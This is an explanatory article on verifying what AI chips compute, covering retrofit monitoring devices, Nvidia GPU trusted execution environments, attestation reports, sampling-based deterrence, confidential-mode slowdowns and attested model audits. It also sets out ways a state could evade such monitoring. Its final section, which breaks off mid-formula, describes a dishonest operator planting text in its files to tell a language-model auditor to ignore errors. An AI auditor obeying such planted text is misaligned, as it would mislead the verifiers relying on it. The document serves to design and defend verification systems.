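# Retrofitted Verification Devices and Trusted Execution Environments for AI Chips

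## What has to be shown about AI chips, and to whom?

AI compute verification is a young field of research on how the owner of many AI chips could show an outsider what those chips are doing. The outsider might be a regulator, a foreign government that has signed an agreement on AI, or a customer who rents the machines. Two kinds of hardware could supply the evidence. The first is a trusted execution environment (TEE), which chipmakers build into the processor. It isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and issues a signed report about it, called an attestation. The second is retrofit devices, which engineers add to machines already in place, such as taps on network cables, sealed enclosures, memory tests and power sensors. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules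 on data-centre computation. They thought it could become possible within a few years, given narrow-purpose verification hardware and a jointly verified data centre to run the checks.

### Chips, clusters and commitments

An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's TPU. A server holds several accelerators and an ordinary processor that sends them work. Servers stack into racks, and fast links join the racks into a cluster that can work on a single job. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters.

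Suppose a data centre has 200,000 GPUs, the size used for the estimates in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), and is divided into about 780 units of 256 GPUs. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that units of roughly this size suit monitoring because the heavy traffic among chips that share one model stays inside the unit. The operator declares that the site only serves approved models, meaning that it only does inference (running finished models to answer requests, not training new ones) and that every model it runs is on an agreed list.

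At full load, the site produces 400 million tokens (word fragments) per second, assuming the rate of 2,000 tokens per GPU per second used by Cankaya and colleagues. No inspector could read that much, and the operator would not allow it because the traffic contains customers' data and the machines hold the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

Cryptography lets an operator commit to evidence without revealing it. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same string. An operator can therefore hand over the hash of a record without letting the recipient read the record. If the operator later produces the record, the recipient can recompute the hash to see whether anything has changed. A digital signature is a value that someone computes from a message with a private key. Anyone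 with the matching public key can check that the message was signed with that private key, but the check doesn't show who held it.

### Seven claims behind one declaration

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the party that makes the declaration the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. The Prover can be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory. It confidentially reports which large clusters it owns and what it ran on them. The Verifier then has to find out whether the report is accurate and complete.

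The operator's one-sentence declaration depends on seven separate claims. The right-hand column shows how each relates to the four verification subgoals (1A, 1B, 2A and 2B) that Baker and colleagues set out.

| Claim | At the 200,000-GPU site | Subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Which chip this is | The GPU under examination is one of the 200,000 that the operator declared | Premise for 2A and 2B |
| Where it is | It sits in this building | Premise for 2A and 2B |
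| What software it loaded | Its firmware and system software are the agreed versions | Premise for any evidence the chip itself reports |
| The declared workload ran as declared | The recorded answers came from the model named in the record | 1A |
| The workload was permitted | That model is on the approved list | 1B |
| Nothing else ran on the declared chips | No unit trained a model or served an unlisted one | 2A |
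| No undeclared chips exist | The operator has no hidden second site | 2B |

Baker and colleagues do not set separate subgoals for identity, location and loaded software, but much of the other evidence depends on them, and a check can easily confirm one without confirming the others. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that current location checks rely on a cryptographic key stored on the chip, which someone with physical access might extract. A correct reply would then show where the key is, but the chip could be elsewhere. Loaded software is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a GPU with genuine firmware will run an unlisted model as readily as a listed one.

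Accuracy (1A) and permission (1B) differ because an operator can be honest and still break the rules, for instance by openly declaring a model that was never approved. Completeness (2A) is a harder kind of claim to prove, because the operator declares that only the listed models ran during the whole period. Evidence that a listed model ran on Tuesday does not rule out that something else ran on Wednesday.

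Baker and colleagues argue that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, since a rational cheat picks the route with the lowest chance of detection. (They note an exception for small violations on several routes that add up to a large one.) By that standard, the work on retrofit devices covers only part of the problem, because Cankaya and colleagues aim at 1A and 2A and leave the other two subgoals out of scope. Even flawless monitoring of the 200,000 GPUs would reveal nothing about a second site. Under *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the version of Cankaya's working paper posted to the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the whole design fails if a government can build data centres the Verifier doesn't know about. The reply conceded the point, called it a very important upstream problem, and suggested that the solutions are more political than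 technical.

Researchers also disagree about how detailed the evidence has to be. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, a single run of input through a model. He argues that totals such as the amount of training computation are of little use for determining whether a listed model is doing forbidden work. He considers such work the hardest violation to detect, and expects a system that detects it to detect unlisted models and secret training too. He also asks readers whether this standard is too ambitious, which is a fair question because it needs far more detailed records.

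### The customer and the rival

Most TEEs in use today serve a different purpose, which is to protect a customer's data on rented hardware. A company that sends confidential data to a rented GPU depends on someone else's software and hardware, as Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) put it in a conference talk, and renting is hard to avoid because large models need so much computing power. The customer worries that the operator's software, or an intruder who has taken it over, will read the data. According to Baker and colleagues, protection against the cloud provider is the more common use of Confidential Computing, the industry's name for this family of chip features.

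Such a customer needs to know which chip has the data, what software that chip loaded and, perhaps, that the job ran as agreed. These are all positive claims about one job, so the customer does not need to know what the other 199,999 GPUs are doing.

A rival state, by contrast, cares little about any single job and a great deal about whether the operator has declared every job. That operator owns the building, can open the servers at leisure, and may have its own government's help. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies collude as one Prover with the best hackers in the world. Physical possession matters because, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), it is common knowledge among hardware-security specialists that someone with unlimited access to a chip can undermine both its attestation and its enforcement of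 signed firmware. A domestic regulator has an easier task because it can require companies to keep records and prosecute those that falsify them.

The Prover has reason to distrust the Verifier too. Cankaya's Verifier is also a hostile state, and it wants to steal the Prover's weights, code and training data. The Verifier therefore needs assurance that the operator has not corrupted any device that watches the chips, and the operator needs assurance that the device is not a spying tool. This second requirement does not arise in the cloud customer's case.

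### Cheating only in secret

Perfect prevention against an adversary that capable looks hopeless, so the usual approach is to assume something about its motives. Cryptographers used to work with two types of dishonest party. Semi-honest parties follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it, while malicious parties will do anything. Protocols that withstood malicious parties tended to be too slow to use. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) added a type in between, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught.

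Their definition contains a number ε between 0 and 1, called the deterrence factor. If a strategy would let a party cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must detect the cheating with probability at least ε·p. A party can still cheat and may get away with it, but this weaker guarantee allows more efficient protocols, mainly through random checks. In their two-party protocol, one side prepares several encrypted copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check that they are correct. With ten copies, a cheat who corrupts one of them escapes this check one time in ten. When a second safeguard is taken into account, the deterrence factor is about 0.9 with ten copies and 0.5 with three.

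Shavit applied the model to AI, with a Prover that breaks a rule only if it can still appear compliant afterwards. Cankaya's condition for deterrence is that the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain.

In the example, suppose the operator secretly uses eight of the 780 units (2,048 GPUs, or about 1% of the site) to train an unlisted model. Each month the Verifier picks 50 units at random and examines their records. A month's sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of the eight, and over four months the chance rises to 88%. A sample of 200 units would have a 91% chance in a single month. These figures hold only if the records of a unit used for the secret training always reveal it, and if the operator cannot rewrite the records once it learns which units the Verifier picked. Commitments prevent the rewriting, but ensuring that the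 records reveal the training is a hard technical problem.

The motive assumption also has weaknesses. Cankaya notes that a hash mismatch does not reveal its own cause, which may be fraud, a cosmic ray or a bug in the checking software. If a cheating state can plausibly blame a malfunction, it has less to fear from exposure, and deterrence weakens. But if the Verifier treats every bug as a treaty violation, false alarms will wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants both sides to measure the ordinary error rate beforehand and agree on steps of escalating disclosure. A state can also rehearse an attack in private on a replica of the monitoring equipment and use it only after it works reliably. Deterrence also depends on how much a state expects to gain by cheating. A government that expects a decisive advantage from one secret training run may accept a high risk of exposure, and changing the sampling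 rate alone would not alter that expected advantage.

### From firmware snapshots to retrofits

Shavit's 2023 proposal put the monitor inside the chip. At random moments the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, would briefly freeze the processor and copy whatever part of the model's weights was in memory. The timing would have to be random, or the Prover could swap in fake weights just before each copy. The Prover would keep the copy, and the firmware would hash it and either store the hash on the chip or sign it and send it to a server the Verifier trusts. For each hash, the Prover would later have to supply a transcript of the training run that produced those weights (the data, the settings and the intermediate versions). The two sides would then check, without exposing the transcript's contents, that the training it describes leads to the hashed weights.

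Inspectors would also examine a random sample of the physical chips for tampering and confirm their serial numbers. The number s they need per monitoring period is

s ≥ [ log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))) ] · (Tₘ / T)

Here p is the desired probability of detection, H is the number of operations in the forbidden training run, a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, C is the number of chips the Prover owns, f is the number of snapshots per chip per day, and Tₘ is the monitoring period in days. The term H/aTC is the smallest share of the Prover's chips that could finish the run in time. The bracketed term after it is the chance that a given chip has logged at least one snapshot during the monitoring period.

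Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a training run within 30 days, assuming an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs and one snapshot every ten days on average. A run of about 10²⁵ operations would require 771 inspections, while one of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ would require only 60, because larger runs need more chips and are therefore easier to find. He focused on training but suggested that similar snapshots could cover inference, which is the stated use of the 200,000-GPU site.

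The proposal has gaps, and Shavit named most of them. The chipmaker writes the firmware and might collude with the Prover to leave a back door. Accelerators also run climate models and other jobs that the Verifier doesn't need to monitor, and he knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish these from the jobs it does. Above all, hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, and many lacked the security features his scheme needed.

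Interest in retrofitting grew out of that last difficulty. Baker and colleagues considered chip features alongside two types of external device, network taps and analogue sensors such as power meters, and noted that engineers could fit some versions to chips already in use. In 2026 *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* examined where in a data centre such taps could go, and Cankaya and colleagues required their device to suit existing sites with 100,000 or more accelerators.

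Cankaya gives three reasons for leaving the chip unmodified. New AI hardware takes years to arrive. Nobody has a method for proving that an advanced chip is free of sabotage from its supply chain. A TEE depends on a single chain of trust through its vendor, which a rival government is unlikely to accept. He wants a retrofit to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

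The newer designs keep the core of Shavit's method, which is to commit to the evidence as it arises and examine a random sample later, but they collect the evidence from outside the chip. Baker and colleagues judge, however, that chip features could ultimately leave the smallest margins of error. The strongest versions of network taps would still need redesigned hardware next to the chip. External devices also depend on the building's security, because a single unmonitored cable would let the operator route work around them. Cankaya therefore assumes inspected wiring, sensors for radio and acoustic signals, and continuous watch over everyone who enters.

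## How does a trusted execution environment on an AI accelerator work?

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already have the chip features that Baker and colleagues compared with external devices. Nvidia released these features for its H100 in July 2023 as a product for cloud customers. It publishes overviews of the design but keeps most of the firmware closed, so much of what outsiders know about how the system works comes from reverse engineering. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the system by comparing intercepted messages between an H100 and its software with Nvidia's patents, so part of its account of which component does what is inference.

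A GPU cannot protect a job alone, because it receives its code and data from the server's ordinary processor, the CPU. The trusted execution environment therefore spans both chips, which usually come from different makers. On the CPU, the job runs in a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that can share a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, belongs to the operator and can normally read everything inside them. A confidential virtual machine blocks that access. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. Nvidia's confidential mode requires one of the two.

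Suppose a hospital rents one eight-GPU server at the 200,000-GPU site to run an approved model on patients' records.

### One job, from power-on to shutdown

The operator turns on each GPU's confidential mode, which takes effect only after a reset. The GPU then boots as a chain of trust, in which each component checks the signature on the next firmware before running it. On the H100, the chain begins with a separate controller made by Microchip, if the board has one. It continues through the GPU's foundation security processor and its system processor, which manages the chip, to a unit called SEC2, which seems to handle attestation. Some firmware comes with the driver and passes through memory that the operator controls, so the GPU checks Nvidia's signature on it before running it.

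Checking signatures this way is called secure boot. In measured boot, the chip also stores a hash of what it loads, so someone can later find out which version ran. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, points out that secure boot requires no secrets on the chip. It needs only the manufacturer's public key, which can be public but must be protected from overwriting. Attestation needs a private key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts that key can forge reports.

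Nvidia burns a unique secret, the Device Identity Key, into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. The GPU signs reports with a second key pair, the Attestation Key, which it derives from this secret and its firmware measurements. Different firmware would therefore produce a different Attestation Key. The GPU uses the Device Identity Key to sign a certificate for the Attestation Key.

The operator also starts the hospital's confidential virtual machine. The CPU hashes the machine's initial contents and assigns the machine a temporary encryption key that the hypervisor never holds. Circuitry in the CPU's memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back.

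The virtual machine and the GPU need a private channel because the operator can watch the PCIe link, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices. Nvidia's driver, running inside the virtual machine, opens a session with the GPU under SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices. A Diffie–Hellman exchange gives both ends the same secret without sending it over the link. The driver and the GPU then derive keys from that secret, with separate keys for different purposes. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100, 32 of which belong to the engines that copy data in and out.

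Attestation comes next. Programs may run on the GPU only after it succeeds, according to NVIDIA's own white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The hospital should also wait for attestation to succeed before it sends anything confidential, including the key to an encrypted model.

The hospital's data then passes through a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer, because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. The driver encrypts the data before placing it there, so the operator can see only ciphertext. The encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches a tag that reveals any alteration. The GPU fetches the data, checks the tag and decrypts the data into a part of its own memory called the compute protected region. The driver and the GPU also count messages and use the count in the encryption, so a recorded message fails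 the check if someone sends it again.

The GPU computes on unencrypted data. The hardware confines its processing units to the protected region, and an attempt to access memory outside that region causes a fault. Only the copy engines can move results out, and they encrypt the results first. Nvidia also switches off the performance counters in this mode, since an observer could use them to infer what the chip is doing.

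When the job ends, the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before the next customer can use it.

### What the report contains and who checks it

A program has to request the attestation report and compare it with what a genuine, up-to-date GPU would produce. The request includes a nonce, a random number that has not been used before. Without one, an operator could record a good report, change the firmware and send the old report whenever someone asked.

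| Part of the GPU's evidence | What it establishes | How the checking program tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The GPU signed the report after the request | Compares it with the number it sent |
| 64 measurement records | Hashes of firmware and of selected settings | Compares them with reference values from Nvidia |
| Version information | Which driver and board firmware the GPU has | Uses it to fetch the matching reference files |
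| Signature | The Attestation Key signed this report, and nobody has altered it since | Verifies it with the public key in the attestation certificate |
| Certificate chain, supplied alongside | The Attestation Key belongs to a GPU that Nvidia made | Follows the chain to Nvidia's root certificate and asks Nvidia about revocations |

The chain has five certificates. The GPU supplies two, for its Attestation Key and its fused identity, and the driver supplies the other three, which lead up to Nvidia's root. The checking program replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, because a corrupted driver could otherwise supply a fake root that makes a false chain look valid.

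Nvidia provides a local version of the checking program, which runs inside the virtual machine, and also offers the check through its Remote Attestation Service. The local version is convenient, but the operator installed the virtual machine, so the hospital needs a way to confirm that the program inside it is genuine.

The CPU's report contains a hash of the virtual machine as it first started, with a signature that traces back to AMD or Intel. The hospital compares this hash with the one it expects. The report also has a 64-byte field that software inside the virtual machine can fill. This field typically holds the nonce and a hash of a public key, which lets the hospital encrypt its secrets to that virtual machine. The hospital relies on both reports because the CPU's report covers the software that talks to the GPU, and the GPU's report covers the GPU itself.

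If the operator ran every eight-GPU server this way, the Verifier would need 25,000 CPU reports and 200,000 GPU reports to cover the whole site once. Computers could easily check that many, but each report describes only the chip that signed it.

A successful check supports two of the seven claims behind the operator's declaration, namely which chip this is and what software it loaded. A match means only that the firmware is a version Nvidia published, which could still have an undiscovered flaw. Nvidia measures only selected registers, because hashing a GPU's whole state and maintaining reference values for it would be impractical. The measurements don't cover the weights in GPU memory, so they don't identify the model. However, software in the virtual machine can hash the model and add the result to the evidence, which is the starting point for attested audits.

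Nvidia makes the chip, certifies its identity, decides which certificates to revoke and publishes the values that count as correct. This matters little to a hospital that already trusts Nvidia's hardware, but Cankaya thinks a rival government is unlikely to accept this single chain of trust.

Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, addresses part of that dependence. It is an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into a CPU, GPU or other processor. It holds the device's secret, measures the first firmware to load and signs evidence about it, much as the proprietary units on the H100 do. Because the circuit design and firmware are public, a foreign laboratory can search them for flaws without the guesswork that Gu and colleagues needed. However, the laboratory cannot tell from the published design whether a factory followed it when making a given chip,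 and the company that sells the chip would normally still certify its identity.

### Encrypted links and fenced memory

Confidential computing on GPUs encrypts data along only some parts of its path. The other parts rely on access rules or on the difficulty of reaching the wires.

| Where the data is | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
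| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, behind access controls and packaging | Sources disagree |
| Links between GPUs in a server | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| Network between servers | Needs encryption in software | Needs encryption in software |

The H100's memory sits in stacks inside the same package as the processor. Nvidia considers the connections between them secure against ordinary probing tools, so it left the memory unencrypted and let the chip run at full speed. Its threat model covers someone who attaches a probe to the PCIe link but excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to reach the wires inside. That exclusion matters far more when the suspect is the chip's operator.

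It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100, an early Blackwell chip, added memory encryption. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also describe data as encrypted in GPU memory, but they assumed the security properties without testing them. Nertney and Mandakolathur present encrypted links between GPUs as Blackwell's addition and do not say that its memory is encrypted. Until Nvidia documents the feature, it is safer to assume that Blackwell's memory depends on the same access controls and packaging as Hopper's.

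The access controls appear to remove most of the host's view. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's main window of control registers, as an attacker on the host might. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the positions returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned error codes, and only 1,042 (0.02%) still returned a non-zero value. Gu and colleagues have asked Nvidia what those registers do, but Nvidia has not explained.

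Researchers examined six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU, and found that some of the data is not encrypted. The driver encrypts the commands it sends to the system processor, but most of the headers around those commands stay readable. An attacker on the host can see when the driver issues a command, and might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers in the headers. Timing also reveals a little about the size of a transfer, because 4,096 bytes take noticeably longer than 256 bytes or less.

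SEC2 can decrypt messages but cannot encrypt them, so the signals it sends to report that it has finished wiping memory are unprotected, and someone could falsify them. The route that matters most to customers carries their data and programs through closed Nvidia software, and Gu and colleagues could not establish how well it is protected. They did not recover a customer's data in any of these tests, and they reported all their findings to Nvidia.

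### From one GPU to a rack

On Hopper, Nvidia first let a confidential virtual machine use only one GPU. One GPU is enough for a small model, but large models need several that constantly exchange results over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between its chips. A later mode, Protected PCIe, lets one virtual machine use eight H100s or H200s and the four switches that connect them. According to Nvidia's announcement, this mode drops NVLink encryption to improve performance but extends attestation to the switches. An attacker who could intercept traffic at the switches might therefore be able to read or alter it.

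Blackwell closes that gap with dedicated encryption circuits on NVLink, but the software came later than the chips. In a thread on Nvidia's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user complained that the links disappeared when he set up a confidential machine with eight GPUs, and he was promised support in an upcoming release. By 2026 the feature worked, and Asad and Grunseid measured it on eight B200s. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* lists it for both the B200 and the B300.

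The protected environment covers only the eight GPUs in a single server, and each 256-GPU unit in the example contains 32 such servers. If a model spans several servers, software in the virtual machines has to encrypt the traffic between them.

Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, is meant to move that boundary outwards. VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack announced in January 2026, encrypts every link across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Four of these racks would hold a unit of 256 GPUs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the same performance as without encryption, but this is the company's own claim. HotHardware reported in August 2026, in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*, that Vera Rubin had begun shipping. Given Blackwell's delay, these shipments are weak evidence that customers can already use Vera Rubin's confidential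 mode at full scale.

Another announced improvement would remove the bounce buffers. Under the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a confidential virtual machine (VM) authenticates a device and checks its measurements before admitting it to the VM's trusted computing base. The device can then read and write the VM's private memory directly. Under a companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), the hardware at each end encrypts the PCIe traffic, so the driver no longer has to do it in software. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO provide the CPU support. The CPU and GPU must both support the scheme, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through.

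Nvidia's white paper describes TDISP as an option for Blackwell on one page and as a future feature on another, so its status is easy to misread. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for Nvidia's version 590 driver still listed bounce buffers as the only method for Hopper and Blackwell. Linux added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more planned for later releases. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support was not yet shipping on the system they used.

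*Confidential LLM Inference* found that in 2025 Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered the older H100 with confidential mode in production, but no cloud offered the B100 that way. According to Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes*, GPU jobs on these nodes require Intel TDX.

### What confidential mode costs

An operator that loses a third of its output to a security feature will probably leave it off, so the slowdown affects whether a Verifier could ever ask for it. The most detailed public measurements come from Asad and Grunseid, who ran the same jobs with confidential mode on and off on one server with eight B200s and Intel CPUs with TDX. They work at Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in showing small slowdowns, but their method was careful and they reported large slowdowns too. SGLang, in the table, is a widely used program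 for serving language models, and batch size is the number of requests in progress at once.

| Job | GPUs | Batch size | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 1 | 64 | 38.9% less output |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, standard SGLang | 1 | 64 | 1.7% less output |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang | 1 | 1 to 32 | Under 1% less output |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 32 | 1.5% less output |
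| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | 32 | 2.8% to 3.6% less output |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 32 | 14.4% less output |
| Training a dense model of 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 8 | Not stated | 13% more time per step |

Confidential mode hardly slows the computation itself. Most of the slowdown on a single GPU arises because the CPU has to send the GPU its instructions over an encrypted channel. Each submission took 3.45 microseconds with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on, a difference of about 12 microseconds. These delays add up because one step of text generation can involve nearly 200 submissions. With a Qwen3.5-9B model at batch size 8, a step took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 in confidential mode. About 185 submissions would account for the extra 2.28 milliseconds, which matches the number the serving software makes per step. Output fell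 by one third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

The added delay depends on the number of submissions, so bundling operations reduces it. Nvidia's software can record a series of operations as a single unit, called a CUDA graph, and submit the whole series at once. In an artificial test with about 181 operations per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long when the CPU submitted the operations separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it submitted them as one graph. Larger batches also reduce the delay per request, because the same fixed delay is spread over more requests.

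The 38.9% loss has another cause. After each step, the server copies the new tokens back to the CPU. SGLang normally does this while the GPU starts on the next step, but in confidential mode the copy blocks everything else and the GPU sits idle. A modified version of SGLang moves the copying to a separate worker, which removes almost all of the loss. The Nemotron model was not affected because its design prevents the copy from overlapping with the next step even outside confidential mode.

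When a job uses several GPUs, encrypting the NVLink traffic between them causes a slowdown that software cannot remove. Encryption reduced the bandwidth for direct transfers between GPUs by roughly 11% to 18% and raised the delay for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. How much this slows a job depends on how often the GPUs have to wait for each other's results. They exchange the most data while the model reads the prompt, so the added delay per token is smaller when the answer is long. Using four GPUs instead of eight for MiniMax-M2.7 roughly halved the slowdown and kept 94% of the output. Encryption slows training more because the GPUs exchange a lot of data at every step. With 8-bit numbers, the same 41-billion-parameter training run took 24% longer per step.

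Asad and Grunseid summarise the performance loss for well-configured inference as 1% to 3%, but that describes their favourable cases. The loss for MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs reached 5.4% at batch sizes of 64 and 128, even with long answers. Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, but its own tests of Qwen3.5-397B on B300s show losses of 1.0% to 7.5% across batch sizes from 4 to 256, with the largest at 128.

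Measurements on Hopper fit the same pattern. *Confidential LLM Inference* reported a 4% to 8% loss on an H100, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend on an H200 with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found that the larger of its two models reached its capacity limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode, an effect that an average loss would not show.

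At the 200,000-GPU site, a 3% loss would equal the output of 6,000 GPUs, and a 39% loss would equal that of 78,000. A site that runs up-to-date software and mostly generates long answers would be near the lower figure. These estimates extrapolate from single servers, but the site's units have 256 GPUs each. Confidential mode currently blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly, so data moving between servers has to take a slower route through both CPUs. Operators increasingly process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, which requires fast transfers between the two. Asad and Grunseid expect this arrangement to be harder under confidential mode, but they did not measure the slowdown.

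## What can attestation show about a chip's workload and location?

An H100's attestation report covers the firmware the chip loaded but not the model in its memory. Showing that an answer came from an approved model also requires a program whose behaviour the Verifier knows, a hash of the model, a hash of the input, and a signature that covers the output.

### From a report to a claim about one job

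Suppose the hospital's virtual machine contains a small program P that loads a model, hashes it, takes a prompt, runs the model and puts the hashes into a fresh report. In simplified form, the hospital receives

Sign( H(P), H(M), H(x), H(y), n )

where M is the model's weights, x the prompt, y the answer, n the nonce and H a hash function. The CPU itself measures only P. The other hashes come from P, and a dishonest P could run one model and supply the hash of another under a perfectly valid signature. The Verifier therefore has to read P's source code, compile it, and confirm that the result has the hash in the report.

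Operators may not want to reveal their software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can support each other, points out that attestation of secret code proves only that something ran correctly. A zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates a fact about data without revealing the data, can show that a hidden program has a desired property, but not that the remote machine is running that program.

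A matching model hash identifies a listed model down to the last weight. Because any change to the weights changes the hash, a mismatch could mean a forbidden model or an approved one that somebody has compressed to save memory.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Someone has to test a model before it goes on an approved list, and neither side wants to show its hand. The developer guards the weights. The auditor guards the test questions, because a developer who saw them could train the model on the answers. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, put both inside a TEE:

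1. The TEE boots from a public software image and generates a pair of encryption keys. It attests to the image and the public key together, so both parties can check that the key belongs to that software.
2. The developer encrypts the model for the TEE and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test code and test data.
3. The TEE decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area that keeps malicious code in the test or the model from altering the earlier measurements. Only one overall score comes out.
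4. The TEE signs the hashes together with the score and publishes them in a public log.
5. When a user later wants to talk to the model, a new TEE fetches the log entry, hashes whatever model the developer loads, and stops if the hashes differ. Each answer then carries an attestation that ties together the model, the prompt, the answer and the test score.

An optional first step covers compressed models. The TEE compresses the model itself and signs the hashes of both versions, so a developer can show that the smaller copy came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an audit of the copy can then substitute for an audit of the full model. This inference is weaker than it looks because the signature doesn't show that the two versions behave the same way.

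Their prototype used AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's CPU-only TEE. It ran a compressed 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversation.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
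| No TEE, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No TEE, 8 cores for the same hourly price | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Nvidia L40S GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The TEE barely slows the CPU down, but it roughly doubles the price because the enclave needs a larger rented machine. Inference in the TEE costs about 48 times as much as on a GPU. The paper gives 21.7 times for the prototype, but by its own figures that is the ratio for an ordinary CPU. The enclave would need 18 minutes to produce what a single GPU at the 200,000-GPU site produces in one second.

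Nearly all of that gap comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as fivefold on a GPU with confidential computing, and the losses that Asad and Grunseid measured on B200s suggest it could be much smaller. The accuracy difference of 7.5 percentage points is harder to dismiss. Compression may not explain all of it, because the GPU run also used a different context size, but it is a reason to doubt that an audit of the compressed copy applies to the deployed original.

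Both parties also have to trust the TEE's maker, which for the prototype is Amazon. They could repeat the audit on TEEs from several makers and let each reader choose which signature to believe. This would make the results harder to forge, but an attacker could then steal secrets such as the weights by breaking any one of the TEEs.

At the example site, this protocol could support two of the operator's claims about any job it covers: that the answer came from the model named in the record, and that this model is on the approved list. It would not detect an approved model doing forbidden work, because the attestations for those jobs would still be valid.

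### A language model as the inspector

A Verifier may want to check things that a test score can't measure, such as whether the serving software records every request or whether a secret program matches its documentation. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes that a language model inside a TEE read the private files and answer questions about them.

The Prover first hashes every file and gives the auditor a signed list of the hashes, so it cannot swap a file during the audit. The auditor can list, read and search the files. The Verifier's own software breaks a broad question into narrow ones and gets back true, false, unsure or error for each. A fixed filter blocks any other reply, including explanations.

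Each answer has four possible values, so it can leak at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A session limited to 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits, too few to extract a 256-bit key. But four sessions could leak 320 bits, so the Prover has to limit the number of sessions as well as questions.

A dishonest Prover has a different opening. It can plant text in its own files that instructs the auditor to ignore errors, and Rowstron accepts that the system cannot keep such text out, because the auditor has to read the files to judge them. What the system does is keep a record. After each request qᵢ and reply aᵢ, both sides compute

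Hᵢ = H( Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ qᵢ ‖ aᵢ )

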